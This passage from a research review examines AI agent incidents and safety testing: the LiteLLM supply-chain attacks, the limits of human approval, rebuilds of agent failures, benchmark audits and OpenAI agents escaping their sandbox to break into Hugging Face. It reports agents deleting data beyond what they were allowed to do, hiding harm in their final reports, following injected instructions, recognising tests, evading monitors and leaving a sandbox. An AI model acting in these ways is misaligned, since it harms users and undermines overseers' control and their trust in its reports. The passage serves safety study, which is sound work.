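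The two attacks on LiteLLM also show how a failure can return after a sensible repair. After the March attack, the project built a release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, and stopped using the kind of long-lived publishing token that the attackers had stolen. Those changes addressed the March attack, which had bypassed the release process. The October attacker took control of the process itself, so LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malware.

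### What approval can and cannot stop

Many agents ask a person before they run a command or send a message. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Help Net Security describes it, an agent may combine any two parts of the lethal trifecta on its own but needs human approval to combine all three. The rule protects the user only if the approver would refuse a harmful request.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may ignore approval requests or click through them, creating an "illusion of oversight", but it presents this as an open question and gives no approval rates. Even a very high rate would be hard to interpret, because most of what an agent asks to do is presumably harmless. A user who approves 999 of 1,000 requests may have refused the only dangerous one, or may have approved it and refused a safe one. A useful study would mix known harmful requests with ordinary ones and record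 how often users refused the harmful ones.

Some attacks never trigger a request for the user's approval. The coding tool Cursor let users approve certain harmless commands in advance to reduce interruptions. According to Help Net Security, a flaw disclosed in 2026 let an attacker alter the agent's environment so that those approved commands ran something harmful. More attentive users could not have prevented this, because the commands were already approved and ran without a prompt.

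Approval can also fail when an attacker impersonates the approver. LiteLLM normally required a special account on a physical device in its office to approve a release, but it had relaxed this rule that week to release more often. Any engineer could then start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway, so the relaxed rule made the attack less noticeable but was not necessary for it.

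### Injected text outside the laboratory

Contests and benchmarks cannot measure how much hostile text agents read. A search of the web could estimate how much exists, but a search that finds instructions to steal passwords would also find researchers' tests, jokes and attempts to improve a product's ranking. Because a page that no agent visits harms nobody, the count would have to be combined with records of what agents read.

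Skill marketplaces provide a partial count of real injections, since the malicious skills there came from real attackers and some contain instructions for the agent. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found enough of these to treat "Agent Hijackers" as one of its two main types, alongside "Data Thieves". So at least some attackers try to manipulate agents through text, which counts against the idea that catalogues contain few real injections simply because nobody attempts them.

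The marketplace data also support the view that attackers prefer easier methods. Persuading someone to install malware worked before agents existed, and it remains the main method in *MalSkillBench*. These results cannot be extended to web pages and email, because a user chooses to install a skill and the agent is supposed to follow it, whereas an attack through a web page or email has to make the agent follow text that it should treat only as information.

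### Are these old risks or new ones?

Cosgrove (2026) argues in a TechRadar opinion article, *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On this view, a company that already has shared passwords, accounts with excessive permissions and exposed servers passes those problems on to its agents. If so, the usual remedies should work, including removing unused access, replacing exposed keys and fixing known bugs.

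Much of the evidence from deployed systems fits this view. A security engineer who had never used a language model would recognize the default keys, the SQL injection, the stolen publishing token and the key that nobody revoked. LiteLLM also disclosed in March that its logs could record customers' keys in readable form, another common mistake. Replacing the exposed key in May would have blocked the route the attacker used in October, without any change to a model.

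Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, agrees that most of the weaknesses behind recent incidents were ordinary, but argues that agents can exploit them with less effort. A human intruder has limited time and may give up before finding an obscure internal server. An agent can try thousands of routes, lose little when one fails, and return to earlier leads. Lorica's main example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where investigators reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days. Most of these actions made no progress, but the intrusion eventually succeeded by combining enough small weaknesses.

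If Lorica is right, a company can become less safe without changing anything, because a flaw that was once too tedious to find is now worth looking for. Shriki's team used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for flaws, which shows that agents can take over some of this work. Attackers targeting LiteLLM's users tried the SQL flaw within 36 hours and the stolen cloud keys within five hours. This speed is weaker evidence for Lorica's view, because criminals have long used ordinary scripts for such jobs, and the delays don't show whether an agent was involved.

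The strongest reason to think that some of the risk is new is that an agent, unlike a badly configured database, may obey instructions in a document written by a stranger. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes an agent's tools and surroundings, where conventional controls work well, from the model, which can fail in ways that traditional security was not designed to handle. Better key management would have helped LiteLLM a great deal, but it would do much less for someone whose agent has loaded a skill that rewrites its goals, because the agent would be using valid credentials that its owner meant it to have.

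## Experiments that rebuild reported incidents

Researchers can find leaked keys by scanning the internet, but to test an explanation of why an agent with valid credentials deleted its owner's data, they have to put an agent in the same situation again and change one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University did this for 96 of the incidents in their ROGUE-AI catalogue.

### How a rebuild works

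Wang and colleagues treat each incident report as a claim with five parts: the agent's task, its environment, a hazard in that environment, the action the agent took, and the resulting harm. For the Replit deletion, the task is to fix a broken search in a demo application, and the environment is a repository under a code freeze. The hazard is a test suite that uses the live database, the action is running those tests, and the harm is the loss of the live records.

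The rebuild runs offline with made-up data. Testing and production share one database, as noted in a file in the repository, and the test suite recreates the table of executives whenever it runs. If an agent edits the search code and then runs the tests to check its work, as a programmer normally would, it wipes 1,206 records.

An agent could also cause harm in this task for some other reason. To rule that out, almost every rebuild has a matched control, a copy that differs only in lacking the hazard. In the Replit control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database. The effect of the hazard on a particular model is then

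effect = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

Pr stands for probability, and "do" means that the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves. This avoids a problem with ordinary records, where a company that lets tests access live data may also be careless in other ways. In the Replit rebuild, the five models tested wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions, so the estimated effect is about 0.5.

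AI coding agents wrote the rebuilds from the reports, and a model from a different company reviewed each one. The coding agents could not add any rule, pressure or hint that the report lacked. Before testing real models, Wang and colleagues ran an agent scripted to act recklessly, which had to cause the harm when the hazard was present and never cause it in the control. After each session, ordinary code inspected the files, databases and sent messages to decide whether harm had occurred.

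### How often current models repeated the harm

The main experiment covered 108 replications of the 96 incidents and 6,439 completed sessions. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions, which used the same tasks without the hazard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it. This is strong evidence that the hazards blamed for the incidents contribute to harm.

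These percentages don't measure how often agents fail in everyday work, because each scenario recreates a problem that had already caused an agent to fail. Wang and colleagues also covered every combination of setting and root cause in their catalogue, including those with only one incident.

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, only some did in 39, and none did in 51. This helps explain why similar incidents happen to customers of competing companies. A customer who switches models but keeps the same shared database still faces most of the danger.

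The 2% figure applies to five fairly recent models, and the choice of model can still determine whether harm occurs in a particular case. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in the Replit rebuild, in its 6 main sessions or in 60 repeats, though other models did. Newer models may do better. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models in the main experiment.

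### Harm with and without an attacker

The table shows the share of sessions with harm when the hazard was present. It gives figures for three of the catalogue's root causes and for all replications with and without an attacker. "Untrusted component" is the catalogue's label for malicious or altered tools and packages.

| Type of replication | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
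|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 43% |
| Untrusted component | 13 | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |
| All without an attacker | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| All with an attacker | 60 | 13% | 37% | 32% | 16% | 26% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that, for all five models, replications without an attacker caused more harm than those with untrusted instructions, such as prompt injections. The gap is large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only one percentage point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When malicious components and other attacks are included, replications with an attacker caused more harm than those without one on three of the five models. The experiments therefore don't show that agents are generally more dangerous without an attacker.

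Malicious components succeeded so often partly because the agent had little chance to avoid harm. In two replications, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. In others, the user asked for a skill and the agent followed the skill's setup steps, as it was supposed to. GPT-5.6-luna ran one malicious installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions.

Researchers built twelve replications of public injection exploits against real products, including EchoLeak. The replications caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with a log, so the models often received the attack but didn't carry it out. But some replications lacked a feature that the original attack needed, such as an interface that loads images automatically. After the researchers revised and reran eight of the exploits, five worked against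 GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between zero and four worked against each of the current models.

The attack text was also fixed and public, and adaptive attackers have beaten defences that blocked almost every fixed message. When models learn to avoid a shared database, the database doesn't change in response, but an attacker can respond to better models by writing a new email. The low rate for injection is good evidence that current models resist many old exploits, but it doesn't show how they would fare against someone trying to get past them.

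### Why the agents took the harmful step

To find out why agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replications that each model had failed most often and changed one element in each. Most of these replications involved no attacker. In the Replit rebuild, for example, they followed each tool output with a warning that the tests drop the production database. They also tried a neutral note of the same length to check whether any extra text would make the agent more careful.

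| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| User repeats the existing rule | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| Task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |

The researchers could test the rule and the safe method only in replications that had one, so the rows don't all cover the same cases. With the same tools and task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped when it was told what its action would do. It caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with the full warning, compared with 58% when the note left out the consequence.

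The transcripts are consistent with this. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier tool output had shown the hazard, but the agent never described it as a hazard in its own text in any of the 164.

Missing information doesn't explain every failure. In a second test, the researchers stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose its next step five times under each of several edits. At least one edit removed the harm in 118 sessions. In 63 sessions, it was enough to remove the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it, and in 53 the agent had apparently not seen the hazard. Some sessions count in both groups. In 42 sessions, mostly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent kept taking the harmful step even when directly shown a warning.

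A rule also failed in a separate experiment based on the start of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion. Half of 70 agents lacked a key they needed for their task, and a configuration file listed a message board that nobody had told them to use. Of the 35 agents without the key, 11 posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In another run, the prompt forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

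Warnings are a limited defence because somebody must know about a hazard to write one, and a company that knows its tests delete live data would do better to change the tests. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that discovers a command's effects automatically. It runs each command in a sandbox, records what changes, and gives that record to a separate model, which decides whether to keep or undo the changes. This helps because the text of a command may not reveal its effect: "make clean" can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

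Wu and colleagues tested Caper, which gives an approving model a record of a command's effects, on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task was paired with a harmless version that used the same command. Harm occurred in 72% of the dangerous tasks without approval and in 8% with Caper, which blocked 1% of the harmless versions. Without the record of effects, the same model blocked 62% of the harmless versions and still allowed harm in 18% of the dangerous tasks. The tests ran without network access because Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox. They also didn't include attackers trying to make a command behave well in the sandbox and badly later.

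### Agents' accounts of what they did

Wang and colleagues did not accept an agent's own explanation as evidence of why it acted, and their results justify this caution. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. Some of these agents may not have detected the damage, but the user would be misled either way. The Replit agent's false statement about its backups was therefore not an unusual kind of error.

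### Which defences worked

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. In some of these, they then changed the form of the harmful action to get around the defence. The table shows the results summed across the five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
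| Checks on tool calls, including limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The details of a check can greatly affect whether it prevents harm. In one replication, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the tool's description.

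The perfect score for confirmation is less impressive than it looks because the simulated user approved only actions the task had asked for. Real users may be less careful. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those requests may well be harmless.

Defences can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defence, but 7 of 27 (26%) when it had to ask for confirmation. It completed 18 of 27 (67%) with data tracking and 57 of 120 (48%) with checks on tool calls. These groups contain different replications, so the figures don't precisely measure how much useful work each defence stops. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a defence, probably because those tasks were easier.

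### What the 89% reproduction rate includes

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of their 108 replications. But in the main runs, at least one of the five current models caused harm in only 57 of them (53%). Another 39 reproduced the harm later. In 23 of these, an older or weaker model such as Llama-3.1-8B repeated the mistake in the unchanged rebuild. The other 16 needed a revised rebuild, for example one that gave the agent more turns or restored a missing product feature.

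The revisions followed rules, and the researchers made the same changes to the controls. In five of the later replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of 100 control sessions. But revising a failed experiment until it succeeds will raise the success rate, so 53% is the more relevant figure for whether today's agents repeat old incidents.

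Twelve replications never reproduced the reported incident. Seven involved destructive commands or cloud servers, three involved agents leaving an evaluation environment, and the other two involved EchoLeak and a data leak through GitHub. These failures don't prove the original reports wrong, because a rebuild may lack the conversation or tool output that led the agent to act.

Wang and colleagues ran two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on rebuilds of ten destructive incidents, three times each, with approval prompts turned off. Both products repeated only one incident, in which an agent copies empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deletes the originals, and they did so every time. In the Replit rebuild, both asked for permission because of the freeze. The same models behaved almost identically in the researchers' own agent software, so the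 products' designs probably don't explain the result. Three safe sessions are too few to show that an incident is rare.

Another check suggests that the overall rates are more reliable than the result for any one incident. A different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. Harm occurred in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the existing ones, but the two versions matched on whether the harm reproduced for only 6 of the 11 incidents.

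### Agents that exceed a harmless request

Other researchers have found harm without an attacker by writing new tasks rather than rebuilding incidents. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four products deleted that file.

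An early test with Claude Code compared 76 scenarios with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where other features of the tasks also varied, the difference was about 3 points and could have been due to chance. Clear limits may reduce unauthorised actions, but the size of the effect is unclear from these results.

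The software around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands asking before it continues. ROGUE-AI ran every model in the same agent software in its main experiment, so its finding that models matter little doesn't rule out large differences between products.

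OpenHands is not clearly the safer product, though. It had the worst average of the four, at 36%, in *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers. *SNARE* concentrated on scenarios that had already produced failures and counted any unrequested addition or deletion of a file. Across all products, 19.5% of its 10,000 runs exceeded the request, but that figure measures how often the method can provoke the behaviour, not how often users encounter it.

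Newer models can also cause this kind of harm while completing the task correctly. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, 150 tasks that had led other models to cause unintended harm. The four models completed 95% of the tasks, but 58% of all runs ended with the task done and the harm present. In one task, the agent merges two files with a script that must be safe to run twice, and it meets that requirement by emptying one of the original files. The rate is high because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that had already led to harm, but it shows that such tasks still lead stronger models to cause harm.

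### Mistakes or permissions?

ROGUE-AI's main comparison can't show whether agents' mistakes or excessive permissions cause incidents, because its controls remove the hazard, which is often a form of access. For example, the Replit control moves the tests to a temporary database, much like the repair Replit made. People would expect this control to be safe whether they blame the agent for running the tests or blame the shared database.

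The warning experiment better separates the effect of the agent's judgement from that of its permissions. It changed only what the agent had read, leaving its permissions and the hazard in place, and harm fell for all five models. An agent's decision can therefore determine whether harm occurs even when its permissions stay the same. The defence tests provide weaker evidence that permissions also matter. Harm was rare when tool calls were checked, even though nobody had improved the model's judgement, but this group of defences combines limited credentials with several other checks.

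Agents' mistakes are a distinct cause, but in these incidents they did damage only where permissions allowed it. To compare the effects of mistakes and permissions, researchers would need to run the same incidents with broad and narrow permissions, each with and without a warning. They would also need to test people, since a programmer new to the Replit project might have run the same tests. Wang and colleagues did not test any.

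The two causes can reinforce each other. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. An agent that does this is more likely to turn an error into a serious loss. Removing the powerful tool would prevent this even if the agent's judgment did not improve.

Users may also believe they have limited an agent when they haven't. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about coding agents. Only 3 involved the failure of a technical control that the user had understood correctly. In 17, a control existed, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Because the episodes came from complaints, they can't show how often such failures occur. They do suggest that some apparent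 disobedience is also a permissions problem, in which the user relied on a limit that didn't cover the agent's action.

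## Audits of the tests that agents are given

Replit might have found the fault before a customer did if it had tested its agent on an application whose tests and live service shared a database. People who blame immature evaluation say that such tests are missing, but they make several separate complaints. They say that tests cover the wrong dangers, use attacks that are too weak, and leave out the tools and permissions a model will have in use. They also say that companies release agents without running tests or publishing the results. Each complaint calls for a different remedy, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

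### Which dangers the tests cover

InjecAgent is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a common scoring method) that measures resistance to indirect prompt injection. It pairs each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 cases. In every case, the attacker's instruction arrives in the tool's output.

Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent's cases with their Agent Incident Registry, which sorts incidents into twelve "surfaces", meaning the kind of product or component involved. They matched each InjecAgent tool to the product most like it, which gave 434 cases for office assistants, 434 for browser agents and 186 for coding agents. InjecAgent therefore covers three of the twelve surfaces. The missing ones include MCP servers, skills and agents' memories. InjecAgent also leaves out failures that involve no attacker, of which the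 registry has 92.

That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because only 38 of the 92 failures involve a generative system that acted. InjecAgent is also designed to test injection, so the omission matters only if a company treats a good score as evidence of general safety. Kumar and colleagues suggest covering the missing failures with tests that contain no hostile text and instead vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery.

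They audited only one benchmark. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. The table shows how many have each danger as a main subject. Benchmarks with more than one main subject are counted under each.

| Danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
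| Memory and stored data | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Unsafe use of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Breaking rules to reach a goal | 4 |
| Harm to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Unreliable or inconsistent behaviour | 0 |

Benchmarks as a whole focus less on attackers than InjecAgent does. In 14 of the 40 benchmarks, the danger comes from the task's incentives or the agent's own tendencies, but few of these resemble the accidents in the incident catalogues. Six test for behaviour such as scheming or resisting shutdown, three put robots in simulated homes, and one uses text-based games.

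A danger can also have many benchmarks that all test it in the same way. The six memory benchmarks all involve hostile content entering what the agent stores or retrieves. The clearest case of a known failure with no public test is an agent losing a safety instruction when it condenses a long conversation. OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails after this happened, and Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests for it.

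In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue that benchmarks also neglect harm to the organisation that deploys the agent, such as leaked passwords, deleted files and unauthorised promises to customers. They say researchers have concentrated on agents that help criminals harm other people. As evidence, they report that their own defence, Nous, caught all 176 harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests for help with crimes such as fraud. But it stopped only 4 of 27 attacks in AgentDojo, where attackers try to do things like send the user's money to a stranger.

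In a further experiment, Zhang and Jiang asked a general-purpose language model to judge the same cases without any special rules. It caught 63% of the harmful AgentHarm tasks and 59% of the AgentDojo attacks, though it also flagged 16% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Harm to owners was therefore not much harder to recognise, which suggests that Nous failed mainly because its developers had written its rules around AgentHarm's tools, such as a command shell, while AgentDojo's agents use tools for sending money and email. AgentDojo has also tested some kinds of harm to owners since 2024, so the category was not entirely missing from existing tests. The experiment is better evidence that a defence can get a perfect score on one test because its developers built it around that test.

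### Why one score cannot stand in for another

A company choosing a model may compare candidates on a single safety score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of benchmark changes the result. The study ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using each benchmark's official code. The three benchmarks that had results for the same 18 models ranked them differently.

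Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm but second from last on InjecAgent. GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent but thirteenth on AgentHarm. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a weak model may look safe because it can't finish the task. These benchmarks measure different behaviour, so they can disagree and still be valid, but none of them can serve as a general safety score.

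A scoring rule can also reward a useless answer. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether a recorded agent session was unsafe, and 52.7% of its records are. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its score is

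F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues scored on R-Judge, all of which could partly tell safe sessions from unsafe ones.

Li and colleagues report that benchmarks agree even less on how to rank newer models. Across 12 models and four benchmarks, they got a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 1 means that all the rankings match. However, one set of scores looks wrong. Li and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as following all of AgentDojo's injected instructions and none of InjecAgent's, although both benchmarks test indirect injection. They attribute the AgentDojo scores to very capable agents following every instruction, but such agents should also have failed InjecAgent. Anthropic's own tests also found that Opus 4.6 followed injected instructions far less often on single attempts.

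The AgentDojo scores may be reversed, so that 100% means the agent resisted every attack. Li and colleagues point out that the scores are consistent across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but they would be just as consistent if they were reversed. Flipping the AgentDojo column in the published results raises W to roughly 0.5, which is moderate agreement. The comparison of 18 older models is therefore firmer evidence that benchmarks disagree.

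### Attacks that no longer tell models apart

Adaptive attackers have beaten defences that blocked almost every fixed message, so a good score against fixed attacks can be misleading. Some fixed tests have also become too easy to be informative. Ten of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested scored zero on InjecAgent, even with its stronger attack wording. Such a test can still detect when a model gets much worse, but it can't show which of those ten is safest.

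Some developers have responded by replacing their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models had come close to the maximum score. OpenAI now uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In GPT-Red's tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. Because OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often. Still, the complaint about weak attacks applies more to older public benchmarks than to the best tests that leading developers now run.

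### Testing a model without its tools and permissions

Most benchmarks simplify the agent's surroundings. Of the 40 benchmarks Li and colleagues surveyed, 34 use sandboxes with real or simulated tools, and only 5 use a more realistic container or a live system. In 26, the agent gets only a fixed, limited set of tools. Another weakness is that 24 measure only safety, whereas AgentDojo also measures useful work.

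Li and colleagues argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools in containers, ordinary requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks where harm was possible. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and scoring, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone. Measuring the effect of realism would require running the same tasks in both kinds of environment. Realism also carries a risk, since agents have caused incidents while being evaluated.

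There is stronger evidence that the software around the model matters. Qu and colleagues found that the same model exceeded its authority far more often in one coding product than in another, so a safety score for the model alone could not have predicted how either product would behave. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally that small changes to the prompt, the surrounding software or the amount of text a model may produce can reverse a benchmark result, yet companies tend to read a good score as a sign that an agent is ready to use.

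### What developers disclose

Information about tests of finished products is scarce. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents about 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025, and asked the developers to correct the results.

| What the developer had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent, not just its model | 4 |
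| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |

Published safety evaluations were more common for the most autonomous agents. Even so, according to the AI Agent Index website, developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

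The 25 of 30 agents without published results may still have been tested, since companies can keep results private. Only four developers gave the researchers substantive comments. Customers can't use unpublished results to choose a product or set its permissions, and outsiders can't check whether the tests covered the right danger.

The Index can't show whether tested agents have fewer incidents, either. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight of the Index's safety categories, while Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Perplexity's browser agent, Comet. Both agents were among the eight with known incidents or reported security concerns. The number of known incidents also depends on how popular a product is and how open its developer is, so we could learn little from a simple comparison.

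The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a newer audit that grades companies rather than agents. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, experts graded nine companies using public material and the companies' survey answers, and did not audit products in use.

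Outside testing can also be brief and concern other dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. Several of the tests it lists concerned cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. A company couldn't learn from those results whether an agent might delete its customer records.

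### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic test with strong attacks may mislead if the model can tell that it is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because they asked the models directly.

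A model that recognises a test may look safer than it is because it behaves better than it would in real use, or more dangerous than it is because it takes a risk when it expects no consequences. The score alone doesn't show which has happened.

OpenAI acknowledges that current models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. Recognition is probably a smaller problem for tests of honest mistakes. An agent that doesn't know a command will delete live data can't avoid the harm just by suspecting a test, though it might check more carefully.

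### When better tests would not help

Incidents also happen through faults that companies already know about. LiteLLM's staff, for example, knew about the exposed key that an attacker later used, so they would have learned nothing new from another test. Developers also release agents that read outside text even though they know that prompt injection sometimes works. A test can reduce harm only if somebody is willing to delay a release, remove a permission or fix a fault because of the result.

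Vendors also can't test every setup their customers create. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, such as those from Salesforce and Zapier, generally let customers choose which safeguards to use. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business decide what triggers an agent and whether its actions need approval, though the business can't inspect the underlying model. A perfect score before release would not protect a customer who later gave the agent full permissions on a live database.

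This objection applies to vendors' tests, but customers could test their own setups. A company could copy its system, fill it with made-up data and give the agent routine work, much as Wang and colleagues did when they recreated the Replit deletion. Such a test would examine the agent's mistakes and permissions together, but it would take time and skill that many customers don't have.

### Has testing reduced repeat incidents?

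The most direct evidence would come from vendors that adopt a test after a particular kind of incident. If evaluation matters, that kind of incident should become less frequent per task at those vendors than at similar vendors without the test. Researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents performed and to separate the test's effect from that of other repairs. Replit, for instance, could have added a test for accidental deletions when it separated its databases, and the separation alone might have prevented the deletions.

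No published study appears to have checked benchmark results against data on incidents in deployment, a gap that Li and colleagues note. Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or determine whether safeguards work.

The closest example is OpenAI's response to the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, which involved OpenAI's own agents. The company added alignment tests that a model must pass before wider internal use. It also reported that Astra never cheated on a test that, according to Transformer, essentially recreated the conditions behind the intrusion. But when the UK's AI Security Institute simulated similar incidents, Astra again went beyond what it was allowed to do, although it often considered that the environment might be simulated. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the intrusion, thought the drop in misbehaviour to almost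 zero on specific tests suggested that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviours without solving the underlying problem.

OpenAI warns that a model with no observed failures in one setting may still be unreliable in others. In a broader simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. Some of that drop may be misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, because Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in the written reasoning they read.

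## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, agents running on two of the models left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen signs of similar behaviour three times in the previous six weeks, and had finished a repair two days before the behaviour returned. The case shows in unusual detail how a failure can recur after an organisation thinks it has fixed it.

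### Six weeks of warnings

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, without many of the safeguards in its products, to find out the most the models could do. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved in the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all had access to the same internal service.

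The chronology comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report, which the company published on 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to the run and let the run continue |
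| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Began new ExploitGym tasks | Resumed the evaluations |
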